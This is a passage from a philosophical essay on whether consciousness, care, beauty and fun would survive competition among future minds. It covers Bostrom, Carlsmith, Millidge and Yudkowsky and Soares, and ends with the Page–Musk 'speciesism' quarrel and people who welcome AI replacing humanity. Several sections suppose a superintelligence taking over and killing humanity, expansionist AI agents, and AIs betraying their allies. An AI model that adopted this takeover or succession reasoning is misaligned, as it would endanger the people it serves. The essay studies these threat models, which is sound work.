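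This objection doesn't refute Moore. We also picture a scene when we think about our children's lives after our own deaths, and that doesn't mean we care only about seeing it. But the objection offers another explanation of the preference, and the preference is the only evidence Moore gave.

Moore later changed his mind, as Lamb (2018) points out in *The Last Man*. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore wrote that nothing seems intrinsically good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He added that nothing seems intrinsically bad without some feeling either, which implies that the heap of filth is no worse than the mountains. He made these claims in his closing remarks, without argument. By 1942 he said outright that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. Moore, the best-known defender of unseen beauty, therefore ended up agreeing with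 Sidgwick about it, though he never became a hedonist.

### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described a man who is the last survivor of the collapse of civilisation. The man destroys every living thing he can, animal or plant, painlessly if that makes a difference. Routley was arguing against the principle that people may do as they wish as long as they do not harm others or risk harming themselves irreparably. The last man satisfies this principle, at least if painless killing doesn't count as harming the animals, but Routley thought he was plainly acting wrongly.

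The man seems to destroy things for the sake of it, so one could blame his motives. Routley therefore added a second case, in which a large population knows it is the last because radiation has left everyone unable to have children. These people humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. Their reasons may be good, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping everyone too busy to worry about extinction. Routley still thought they behaved badly, because they would leave behind an ugly and largely wrecked world.

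Lamb argues that these cases establish less than later writers assumed. Routley was attacking a principle about what people may do, and in 1973 he did not mention intrinsic value. An act can be wrong without making the world worse, as when someone breaks a promise to the dead and no one is harmed. The last man case is also a poor test of the value of beauty, because the man kills animals that might have gone on enjoying their lives.

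Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, proposed a cleaner case in 1974, in which everyone will die next Christmas Day and some outstanding works of art will be destroyed at the same moment. Benn thought that anyone who cared about art would regret the loss of the art in addition to the deaths. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Those who do may be unable to stop loving the art while they imagine the case, just as a parent cannot calmly consider a pill that would end parental affection.

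Another philosopher, Don Mannison, held that nothing has value in a world without valuers. He asked what anyone could say to a large group of people who felt no regret about the forests or the paintings. A survey would show how many people had the intuition, but not whether they were right. Routley's defenders could ask the same about any basic moral judgement, including that pain is bad. But everyone has felt pain, so people who disagree about it have much more to go on than people who disagree about the last man. Unseen beauty may be worth a little, and it would be reasonable to use it to break a tie between otherwise equal futures, but it is a weak reason to call an uninhabited future good.

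### Happy people who find nothing beautiful

Suppose engineers create a civilisation whose members see and hear as well as we do, love one another and enjoy difficult problems, but have no aesthetic sense. They look at a sunset only to predict tomorrow's weather. They can write down every note of a fugue and explain how the parts fit together, but they have no desire to hear it again. Their houses are warm, solid and identical. Other pleasures make up for the ones they lack, so they are as happy as people who enjoy art.

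A hedonist would say that a future without art loses nothing of value if its people are just as happy, and would say the same of a world where nobody discovered chocolate. On an objective list theory that includes the appreciation of beauty, people without art are missing something good, however happy they are.

Moore still held something like the second view in 1912. He compared a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in breaking crockery with someone who fully appreciates *King Lear*, and found it almost impossible to believe that their states of mind would be equally valuable if they were equally pleasant. The comparison is a little unfair, because the drunkard makes us think of hangovers and broken plates. Someone who gets the same pleasure from sorting buttons would be a fairer example. *King Lear* is a good choice, though, because it is harrowing to watch, and people who love it rarely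 say they had a pleasant evening. A hedonist can insist that they get enough pleasure from it to explain why they go, but it is hard to identify that pleasure except as whatever makes them value the play.

Some people hear music normally and enjoy food, company and money as much as anyone, but get no pleasure from music. They lack part of the aesthetic sense, yet hardly anyone would say that their lives are not worth living, or even much worse than other people's. Someone who also got no pleasure from painting, landscape or poetry would miss a good deal more, but could still have friendship, discovery and jokes. The aesthetic sense therefore seems to be a component of a good future but not essential to one.

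How much a good future needs an aesthetic sense depends on what else would disappear without it. Mathematicians admire elegant proofs, and people in love usually find each other beautiful, so a civilisation with no aesthetic sense might also have duller science and less affectionate marriages. Yudkowsky, who left beauty off his list, may have thought that boredom would lead to art anyway, but the happy people in this example could relieve their boredom with mathematics.

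### Music in every society

If a good future should contain art, it matters whether that art has to resemble ours. *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an optimistic future in which machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy and make art that we could understand no better than a caveman could James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Alexander says it would still be art, "and beautiful in its own way". That is reassuring only if a taste for beauty can take very different forms and still be recognisable as a taste for beauty.

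The best evidence about humans concerns song. Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and diversity in human song*, searched a database of ethnographic reports on 315 societies. The reports mentioned music in 309 of them, and other documents confirmed that the remaining six had it too. They then examined 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies, chosen to represent different parts of the world and to be mostly independent of one another. The descriptions varied mainly in how formal, lively and religious the occasion was. On each of these three dimensions, the variation within a typical society was about six times as large as the variation between societies, so a society that has solemn funeral songs will generally also have soothing lullabies and rowdy dances.

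The team also collected 118 recordings from 86 societies and played them to 29,357 website visitors, who guessed which of four purposes each song served. Random guesses would be right a quarter of the time.

| Purpose of the song | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Dancing | 54.4% |
| Soothing a baby | 45.6% |
| Healing | 43.3% |
| Expressing love | 26.2% |
| All songs | 42.4% |

Listeners who had never heard traditional music did almost as well as everyone else. But a person could recognise that a foreign song is a lullaby without finding it beautiful. The sixfold difference also concerns the occasions on which people sing, not how the songs sound. Mehr and colleagues provide strong evidence that all human societies make music, and weaker evidence that they share a taste in it.

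Other research suggests that tastes vary a good deal. According to *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography*, people in some cultures prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones much more than people in others do, so culture probably shapes even this apparently basic preference. *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* compares 5,242 songs and finds more ornamentation in those from speakers of Sino-Tibetan languages and more regular rhythms in those from speakers of Atlantic-Congo languages.

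Cova et al. surveyed more than 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that most did not treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for everyone. Sidgwick thought that people who called beauty objective meant that one standard of beauty was valid for all minds. If Cova's respondents are typical, relatively few people believe in such a standard, so most would have no grounds for calling a successor's music bad just because they disliked it.

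### What people and frogs both like

Darwin thought that some animals "have nearly the same taste for the beautiful as we have". James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* by asking 4,196 people online which sound they liked more in each of 110 pairs from 16 species of birds, frogs, insects and mammals. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred. Female túngara frogs, for example, choose a call with an extra flourish over a plain one about 84 per cent of the time.

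Across all the pairs, people agreed with the animals 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 56.4 per cent for pairs where the animals preferred one sound by at least two to one, and to 59.5 per cent where they preferred it by at least three to one. People also answered about a twentieth of a second faster when they chose the sound that the animals liked.

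These percentages look tiny, but people were not very consistent with themselves either. When they heard the same pair twice, they gave the same answer only 63 per cent of the time. Suppose each person has a real preference and reports it three times out of four. They will then repeat their answer with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625,

which is close to what the researchers found. In that case, people whose real preferences matched the animals' perfectly would still agree with them only 75 per cent of the time. A result of 56.4 is about a quarter of the way from chance to that ceiling. This is a rough calculation, since people are presumably surer about some pairs than others, but it suggests that the shared taste is modest and not negligible.

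People and animals agreed most clearly about calls with trills, clicks and other adornments, about lower-pitched frog calls, and about the older of two kinds of cricket song. But zebra finches prefer the songs of males that learned from a tutor, while people preferred the songs of males that grew up without one. Bird-watchers and expert musicians agreed with the animals no more than other people did. No single feature of the sounds predicted both human and animal preferences, so the basis of the shared taste is still unknown.

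If people had simply inherited these preferences from a common ancestor, we would expect them to agree more with monkeys than with crickets. James and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups of animals, although 16 species are too few to rule one out. They suggest that many species find some sounds attractive because of how nervous systems process sound. This makes human taste look less parochial, but only among creatures that have ears and choose mates. We can infer little from it about minds that receive sound as a column of numbers. A frog also might not enjoy the call it hops towards, so the experiment may show that we like what attracts frogs without showing that frogs have an aesthetic sense.

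### Showing off, side effects and compression

Evolution may have produced creatures that dance and write poetry because these behaviours are signals that are hard to fake, which is one explanation Bostrom discusses. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so peahens that like big tails get healthy mates. Similarly, a good poem is evidence that its writer has wit and spare time. Art of this kind exists because individuals need to impress one another, and it is uncertain whether competition would preserve that need in the future.

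Alexander takes the signalling account seriously for art in general but suspects that music is a spandrel, a trait that is a side effect of other traits. Our brains have to follow rhythms, understand speech and respond to cries, and music may please us because it exercises those abilities in an unusually concentrated way.

The two accounts make different predictions about successors. If art is display, rivals with very different minds might all develop some form of it, but Alexander points out that AIs whose individuality differs from ours might not. If music is a side effect of the human brain, a mind with a different structure might compete fiercely and have no music. The descriptions that Mehr and colleagues collected include people singing quietly to themselves, which is some evidence against the view that music is only display. But a person can practise alone, and a lullaby may signal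 to a baby that a parent is paying attention.

A third account would make the taste for beauty far less specific to humans. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2008) starts from the idea that learning a pattern lets you store information in less space. Someone who has seen many faces can remember a new one by recording only how it differs from a typical face. Schmidhuber proposes that, among comparable things, an observer finds most beautiful the one they can describe most briefly. He equates a thing's interestingness with the rate at which its beauty changes, which is how fast the observer's description of it is getting shorter.

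Suppose a piece of music has 1,000 notes and a listener at first needs four bits to record each one. On later hearings she notices a repeated theme, then a variation on it, and eventually she notices almost nothing new.

| Hearing | Bits she needs for the whole piece | Bits saved since the last hearing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | none yet |
| Second | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Third | 1,500 | 1,000 |
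| Fourth | 1,450 | 50 |

By the fourth hearing, the piece is at its most beautiful to her but has nearly stopped being interesting. The theory also explains why nobody watches a dark screen or random static for long, because viewers have already learned the dark screen's pattern and static has no pattern to learn.

Schmidhuber thinks a drive to find new patterns helps almost any learner with limited computing power, so we should build it into artificial agents. If he is right, successors would probably have something like an aesthetic sense, though they would find different things beautiful because they would have learned different things first. But the drive might only be a means to better predictions, and a paperclip-maker would drop it, like any other kind of exploration, once it no longer helped it make paperclips.

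The theory leaves out a great deal about beauty. Schmidhuber deliberately excludes emotional reasons for calling a song beautiful, such as its association with a first kiss, whereas Moore thought fitting emotion was half of appreciation. Brevity of description also seems the wrong measure for some preferences that people share with animals. A frog call with a flourish presumably takes longer to describe than the same call without one, yet both frogs and people prefer it. A file-compression program produces short descriptions, but there is no reason to think it finds anything beautiful.

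### Why the origin of a taste doesn't settle its worth

Bostrom's examples suggest that explaining why people make art doesn't settle whether art is valuable, though it can be deflating to hear that people paint to attract mates or that music is a side effect of hearing. He doubts that every costly display is worth having. Among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at ceremonies, and young men's posturing can end in gang violence. He wonders whether the displays of future creatures would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. If humour, poetry and gang violence can all arise from the need to impress, and we still think that humour and poetry make life better and gang violence makes it worse, then the need to impress can't decide their value.

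We already accept that explaining why we value something doesn't settle whether it is worth valuing. Parents love their children because that love helped their ancestors' genes survive, but learning this gives nobody a reason to love their children less. Someone who discovers why she enjoys Haydn learns something about herself, but not whether listening to Haydn is a good use of her time.

These evolutionary explanations give hedonism some support, but they don't show that only pleasure is good. A hedonist could argue that if evolution explains our love of music without assuming that music is good, then perhaps only the pleasure of listening is good. But evolution also explains our love of pleasure without assuming that pleasure is good, so the hedonist needs another reason to treat pleasure differently. Arguments that evolution undermines our values usually threaten kindness and happiness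 as well as art.

An explanation can count against a taste when it reveals a mistake. If someone is moved by an old forest partly because she half believes the trees are aware of her, she should trust that part of her reaction less once she notices the belief. The signalling and side-effect accounts don't imply that music lovers are making this kind of mistake, because enjoying a melody doesn't require any belief about where the enjoyment came from.

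The origin of the taste matters more to anyone who designs new minds. If it is a side effect of how human brains work, minds with a different structure won't have it unless someone deliberately adds it. The designers would then have to choose between copying human tastes and giving the new minds a general capacity to develop their own. The second choice might produce music that no human could bear to hear, but if it really moved the new minds, it would be hard to say what the future had lost.

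## Whether competition would keep these qualities or remove them

Any civilisation that builds spaceships will have arithmetic, and one that lost it would soon have to work it out again. If consciousness, concern, aesthetic sense and fun are like arithmetic, the far future will contain them whoever is in charge, and nobody needs to protect them. But they may be more like a language, which can die out even though there is nothing wrong with it. In that case, someone has to choose to keep them, and may have to give up other things to do so.

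Life on Earth began with creatures that presumably felt nothing, and billions of years of competition have produced minds, music and friendship. Bostrom calls it "Panglossian" to conclude from this that evolution will go on leading somewhere good. Our history is poor evidence that progress was likely, because we would see a similar history even if progress were rare. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the other planets and see a long record of progress. Even if progress was likely until now, it could stop.

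Carlsmith discussed whether goodness can compete in a 2025 talk and again in an interview, Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*. He imagines a small fish that gives rise to a bigger fish, which eats it. A middle-sized fish might reason that making bigger fish has gone well so far, since it produced middle-sized fish, but it would be wiser to be glad of the process and stop it at middle-sized fish.

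### All work and no fun

Bostrom's story of the Mindless Outsourcers ends with nobody conscious. In his other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers are still conscious but have almost nothing worth experiencing. The most successful do nothing but intense, repetitive drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. Those who make time for jokes, love affairs or sport produce slightly less and lose out over time.

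Competition might remove these qualities even though evolution has not stopped people today from having plenty of fun. Bostrom argues that humans are out of evolutionary equilibrium: our desires suited our ancestors' circumstances and no longer maximise our number of descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men want to. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology stood still, biological or cultural evolution would probably bring our desires back in line with reproduction. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

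Slow reproduction also protects us. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and human children take about fifteen years to mature. An uploaded mind could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult. If uploads doubled every day, one would become more than a billion in thirty days. No economy could keep up, so incomes would fall until they barely covered the cost of running a mind. A worker who took an afternoon off might then be unable to pay to keep running.

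If art is a way of showing off, as the signalling theory holds, competition might preserve it. Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads would not need mates. There may also be more efficient ways to prove one's qualities. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on Rolex watches, and an auditing firm might one day inspect a mind directly and certify that it is clever or loyal. Finally, any displays that survived might be pure waste, like the Kwakiutl ceremonies.

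Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that stay conscious and keep pursuing worthwhile activities for their own sake. They could lose in two ways. Rivals could take everything they own and drive them extinct, as one species drives out another. Or they could keep what they have while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Suppose they start with 99 per cent of the wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year, while rivals who never stop working start with 1 per cent and increase it by 3 per cent. The rivals catch up after about 470 years. After a thousand years the eudaemonic agents own only about 0.6 per cent of the total, although they are about 400 million times richer than when they started.

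Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. But how bad it is depends on whether the rivals take resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had. He accepts that unconscious robots that owned property could benefit eudaemonic agents if they increased total resources so much that those agents ended up with more, despite having a smaller share.

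### Taxes and a world authority

One remedy would be to prevent the joyless competitors from appearing. Advanced civilisations could probably eliminate copying errors in uploaded minds, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine with other minds, and nobody could foresee all the results. Preventing every such change might require a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself, which Bostrom thinks would be bad in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves thousands of times and give up leisure to get ahead.

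He therefore prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that stay whole. Suppose that hiring a module cuts the cost of keeping accounts by 60 per cent and of writing a letter by 5 per cent. With a tax of 10 per cent of the original cost, minds would still hire help with their accounts but would write their own letters. Outsourcing would continue where it saved the most, and the government could adjust the rate to keep eudaemonic agents thriving.

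Bostrom argues that a subsidy may be necessary even if people who value joyful lives spend their own money on them. Powerful rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour the rivals. The agents' own values might also drift, or their children might not share them. The survival of such agents is also a public good. A million people might each be willing to give a day's pay towards it if everyone else did too, but each can see that one day's pay will make no difference, so nobody gives anything.

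These policies would fail if only one country adopted them, because it would fall behind neighbours that cared only about output. Its leaders might abandon the policies even earlier, as soon as they foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an enormously powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone shares and enforces.

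He admits that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Past tyrannies had rivals that could defeat them and neighbours their victims could flee to, but this one would have neither. A singleton could therefore do more harm than the competition it was meant to control, particularly since he doesn't claim to know that competition will turn out badly. He argues only that a singleton would be necessary if it did, and leaves open what anyone should do now.

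His paper also describes a less planned route. A war for resources would probably not simply pit eudaemonic agents against the rest. Mixed alliances would form, and advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an ally, perhaps by letting the ally inspect and alter their motives. Some eudaemonic agents might then end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. Inefficient animals can't make such deals, so we can't assume that inefficient people would die out as those animals do. But the war would be destructive and risky, and the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

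### Who is competing, and for what

Carlsmith separates three things that Bostrom's scenarios tend to conflate: labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children, who don't have to be good at fighting, are what the parents value. Carlsmith told Forethought that human labour will probably stop being competitive once AIs can do everything better, but that very competitive AIs could still serve human values.

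This makes All-Work-And-No-Fun look less inevitable. The drudges could be unconscious machines, and their owners could spend the proceeds on music and friendship. The owners would still grow more slowly than rivals who spent nothing on music, but the difference might be tiny. If it were a hundredth of a percentage point a year instead of a whole point, the rivals in the earlier example would need about 47,000 years to catch up. That is much longer than recorded history but far shorter than the life of a star, so the separation would delay the problem considerably without removing it.

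Some kinds of competition leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, at least in theory, because nobody wants the race and advanced civilisations may become better at making binding agreements.

He worries more about agents that value expansion for its own sake. Forethought's interviewer, Fin, described utopian gardeners who share a planet with an industrial swarm that wants growth at any cost. The gardeners could lose because they are too gentle or too slow, but they could also copy the swarm's methods until they had secured some territory, and then go back to gardening. If copying always worked, good values would be at no disadvantage.

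Carlsmith gives several reasons why competition might not keep these qualities. The gardeners might refuse to lie or steal, or the most efficient way to run an economy might involve exploiting workers who suffer. Ships might also be able to reach the next galaxy one per cent faster by burning most of the galaxy they are in. Neither gardeners nor a paperclip-maker would want to do that, since both want to use the galaxy for something. Agents that care only about expanding would do it, and they would have no reason to sign a treaty against it because they don't regard it as waste.

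He called these agents "locusts" in his talk but later became uncomfortable with the word, because it treats them as pests and encourages us-and-them thinking. The traditional answer is to stop such agents from arising, or at least from becoming powerful, which may require frightening restrictions. Ending all competition might take "fractal totalitarianism", with control at every level of society where one pattern can outgrow another. But he thinks restricting a few kinds of competition may be enough, just as market economies already restrict violence. He also fears that a civilisation that shut down competition would stagnate and lock in today's morality, which he considers incoherent and in great need of improvement.

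Carlsmith argues that knowing what is good isn't enough if acting on it is a disadvantage. He is answering people who hope that the winners would be too intelligent to miss what is really good, since a mind that has mastered physics should be able to discover any moral truths. If false beliefs about one branch of mathematics made people more powerful, then under enough competitive pressure the survivors would be brilliant mathematicians who were always wrong about that branch, or who knew the truth and ignored it. The same could happen with morality, so the hope fails unless competition ends early enough for the winners to still care.

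### The case that competition made us kind

In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge defended competition in a keynote talk in San Diego. He was responding to a fear he associates with Scott Alexander, that competition among many AIs would turn them all into identical machines for gathering resources. His first reply is that the harshest competition in nature hasn't produced that kind of uniformity. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the others. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so species specialise. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

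The plankton suggest that competition is compatible with variety, but variety would not make a good future if nothing were conscious. Millidge's more important argument is that human values themselves came from competition. He thinks affection exists because friends help each other survive, and play and curiosity exist because they help animals explore. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else, so both help to enforce fairness. Cultures then turn these drives into abstract ideals such as justice and charity. If competition produced all this in humans, and something similar in other mammals, it might do so again among AIs.

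Millidge does not expect this to happen everywhere. He lists conditions that cooperative values need and describes how AIs might fail to meet them.

| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can unite against a bully | One AI might be stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Both sides profit from peace | An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have little to offer each other |
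| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories and longer lives might strengthen this condition |
| The possibility of cheating | Agents need norms to deter it | AIs might read one another's minds and make cheating impossible |
| Separate agents | There is somebody else to be fair to | AIs might merge |
| Limited computation | Simple rules are cheaper than working out each case | AIs might be able to work out each case |

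The last condition may be the most fragile. Suppose a thief gains 2 from each of four thefts in every five, but is caught on the fifth and loses 20. Stealing at every opportunity loses 2.4 on average, so "never steal" is a better rule. An agent that could always spot the safe opportunities would gain 1.6 on average, minus the effort of working out which they were, measured in the same units. As long as that effort is above 1.6, honest agents do best. Once it falls below 1.6, the calculating agent does better, and the rule against stealing disappears along with whatever attachment people had to it. Millidge says that a society of such agents would still cooperate and look like a civilisation, but would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

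Good behaviour can also become so easy to enforce that nobody needs good character. Millidge considers it a real possibility that AIs could inspect each other's thoughts and so cooperate far better than humans do. Inspection would enforce good behaviour more efficiently than the police did in the civilisation without concern, and the AIs would have no use for trust, at least as humans know it.

Several commenters on Millidge's talk thought he had blurred the difference between cooperation and care. One contrasted valuing friendship for its own sake with being friendly because it is useful. A child who learns to ask her parents for lifts drops the habit once she can drive. An AI might drop its friendly habits just as easily, and could betray its allies as soon as circumstances changed. Another commenter was glad that corporations have reputations and can keep agreements, but thought a world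 containing only corporations would be dead. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species, which have very little power over us.

Millidge conceded much of this. He thinks that competition can produce goodness and that it did in human evolution, but not that it always does. This fairly weak claim is compatible with Bostrom's. Evolution gave humans real affection partly because our ancestors couldn't calculate the value of each friendship, and designers or future competitors may find ways to get the benefits without the affection.

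### Preserving the conditions instead of a list

If our values came from particular conditions, we could try to preserve those conditions and let new minds develop their own values, instead of choosing which qualities to build in. Animals provide some support for this idea. Spiders and sea urchins seem to tolerate endless monotony, whereas parrots and dogs suffer from it. Animals that live a long time and face changing surroundings have to learn, and those that learn most tend to get bored. A future full of intelligent rivals would keep changing, so its inhabitants might stay curious without anyone requiring it. In the explore-exploit calculation, too, an agent keeps searching as long as its options keep changing.

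A great attraction of this plan is that it doesn't lock in anyone's present opinions. Successors could value things no human has thought of, as long as they had to live with equals they couldn't crush or ignore.

But the conditions that made humans affectionate also made them cruel, and the Babyeaters' conditions gave them both honour and the habit of eating their children. We can't select only the results we like without something like a list in mind. It is also unclear who would maintain the conditions. Keeping power roughly equal for millions of years means stopping anyone from growing too strong, which would take either a very durable balance among rivals or an authority much like Bostrom's singleton. The proposal also doesn't protect qualities that are good but useless.

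### A forecast about consciousness

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not think a quality will survive just because it is useful. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would care about consciousness. They think it even less likely that it would care about happy experiences. They expect such an AI to take over, rather than a long competition among equals, but their reasons mainly concern efficiency and so apply to both cases.

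The central idea is that a mind can get the practical benefits of a human emotion without having the emotion. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another of the supplements, uses curiosity as an example. If you hear a strange squawk from the bathroom, you want to know what it was, and you enjoy finding out. A different mind might have noticed that odd noises are often worth investigating and that discoloured patches of ground are worth checking only when that takes little effort. It could then investigate both without feeling anything, and get better at judging what to investigate. This might even work better than human curiosity, which makes legends about Thor more appealing than the physics of lightning.

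Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that such a mind would want to add the missing emotion. Few people would take a drug that made them feel delighted whenever they opened a car door. They already open car doors when it is useful, and if they came to love it they might spend all day doing it. An AI that wanted only titanium cubes would see a pill for curiosity or happiness in the same way. It could correctly predict that it would be glad to have taken the pill, and still refuse because taking it would lead to fewer cubes.

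*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* extends the argument to consciousness. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human players, presumably without experiencing anything. Fireflies make light with an enzyme, while deep-sea anglerfish house glowing bacteria, so the same problem can have different solutions. Consciousness may help humans reflect on their own thinking, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect there are other ways to do this. Even an AI that started out conscious might find more efficient methods and discard the machinery that made it conscious, unless it valued consciousness for its own sake.

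Deep Blue only played chess, so it is weak evidence about minds that must understand themselves and the whole world around them. The comparison with animals that glow also doesn't settle whether other minds must be conscious. Fireflies and anglerfish both produce light, but they use different chemistry. If consciousness is like the chemistry, other minds can do without it, but if it is like the light, every mind that reflects on itself will be conscious, however it is built.

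Yudkowsky and Soares give a small chance to a future in which conscious AIs kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilisation with its own art. They say they don't know how to settle the question, and that their number is what they would offer if forced to make one up. They would consider such a future an atrocity, but a less complete loss than a universe in which nobody is left to enjoy anything.

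### Quality by quality

For each quality, there is something useful that competition would probably preserve and something valuable that it might not.

| Quality | Likely to survive because it is useful | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Keeping track of one's own thoughts | Any experience of having them |
| Concern | Cooperation, good reputations, punishment of cheats | Wanting others to do well for their own sake |
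| Aesthetic sense | Finding patterns | Delight in beauty, and art that brings no advantage |
| Fun | Exploration and practice | Enjoyment, and play that teaches nothing useful |

Consciousness is the hardest of these qualities to predict. Carlsmith pointed out to Forethought that AIs will have to solve many of the same problems as human brains, including modelling themselves and their surroundings. If consciousness comes with that kind of self-understanding, a hypercompetitive world would be full of conscious minds. But he also compares us to people who don't understand flight and build a machine that looks like a bird. The machine has wings and may even flap them, but it probably doesn't fly. If consciousness also depends on specific features, minds that resemble ours in most respects could easily lack it. Even if the workers were conscious, they might still live like the drudges in All-Work-And-No-Fun.

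Millidge and his critics both expect capable agents to cooperate when it benefits them, but they disagree about whether those agents would also have any concern for others. The answer matters most for those with nothing to trade, such as the sick baby in the civilisation without concern. Human parents look after such babies because evolution made them love their children. An upload that reproduces by copying itself has no babies to love, so even a fairly optimistic account of cooperation gives little reason to expect tenderness towards the weak.

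Beauty can be useful too. A sense of elegance helps mathematicians find new theorems, and music helps people remember things and act together. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* mentions these uses but treats them, like curiosity, as work that a mind could do in other ways. If Schmidhuber is right that finding patterns is what makes things interesting, competition might keep more of the aesthetic sense than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But it would favour patterns that helped somebody win, so a designer might still admire an elegant engine even if nobody had time for string quartets.

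Competition might likewise keep only some parts of fun. Any successful agent will explore, and young or newly made minds may need to practise before they can do serious work. Some forms of play would therefore be useful, but they wouldn't have to be enjoyable or continue once they stopped teaching anything. Humour is the least likely of these qualities to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine pleasure and consciousness arising again because these might be simple solutions to problems that many minds face. But scientists still disagree about what problem humour solved, so it is hard to see why a different civilisation would need to develop it.

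## The dispute between Larry Page and Elon Musk over "speciesism"

Some people would not mind if human jokes and friendships died out, as long as something more capable replaced us. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly told Elon Musk something like this and called him a speciesist for preferring humans to digital minds. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against other animals, by analogy with racism. If Page's accusation is fair, it also weakens the case for the four qualities, because humans drew up the list from things humans happen to like.

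*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the quarrel, and its sources include two guests from the party where it took place. In July 2015, on the first night of Musk's 44th birthday celebrations in Napa Valley, the two friends talked by a fire pit after dinner while other guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page eventually lost patience and called Musk a speciesist, which Musk later described as "the last straw".

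Musk told the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its non-profit mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. In the testimony quoted by The Ringer (2026), Musk said he asked Page, at Page's home, what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans, and Page said "that will be fine as long as AI survives". Musk had an interest in making Page sound alarming, since the story supported his case. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost in May. None of these accounts includes Page's own version.

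Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, dates the quarrel to a birthday party in 2013 and describes a rather different argument. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, and Page asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable. They often argued about AI late at night, so they may well have said all of these things. But in Isaacson's version, both men value consciousness and disagree only about whether it has to be human, whereas in Musk's testimony, Page asks only that AI survive, and so would apparently be content with the Mindless Outsourcers.

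### What people who welcome successors hope to keep

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium held in New York in September 2025 for people who hope that AI will replace us. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor". He argues that the capacity to have experiences and to matter morally may be the rarest and most valuable thing in the universe. He compares this capacity to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and value we can't imagine, we should let it.

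Faggella's argument is strong because most of its opponents already accept its main premise. Anyone who thinks consciousness matters, whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, needs some further reason to prefer humans. But his argument also requires that consciousness continue, so he would have to reject a successor without experience, however intelligent it was.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, relies less on consciousness. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* names him as a leading example of what the writer David A. Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable. His reasons were that no single authority speaks for humanity and could stop it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond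 the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He added that we can choose how to feel about this, and might see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them.

Even if all four steps are correct, they don't show that succession would be good, any more than the certainty of death shows that dying is good. Sutton's remark about offspring makes succession more attractive than the four steps do. Parents are usually glad when their children surpass them, and don't insist on sharing the same tastes. But most parents would be horrified to learn that their child felt nothing at all, or had killed the rest of the family.

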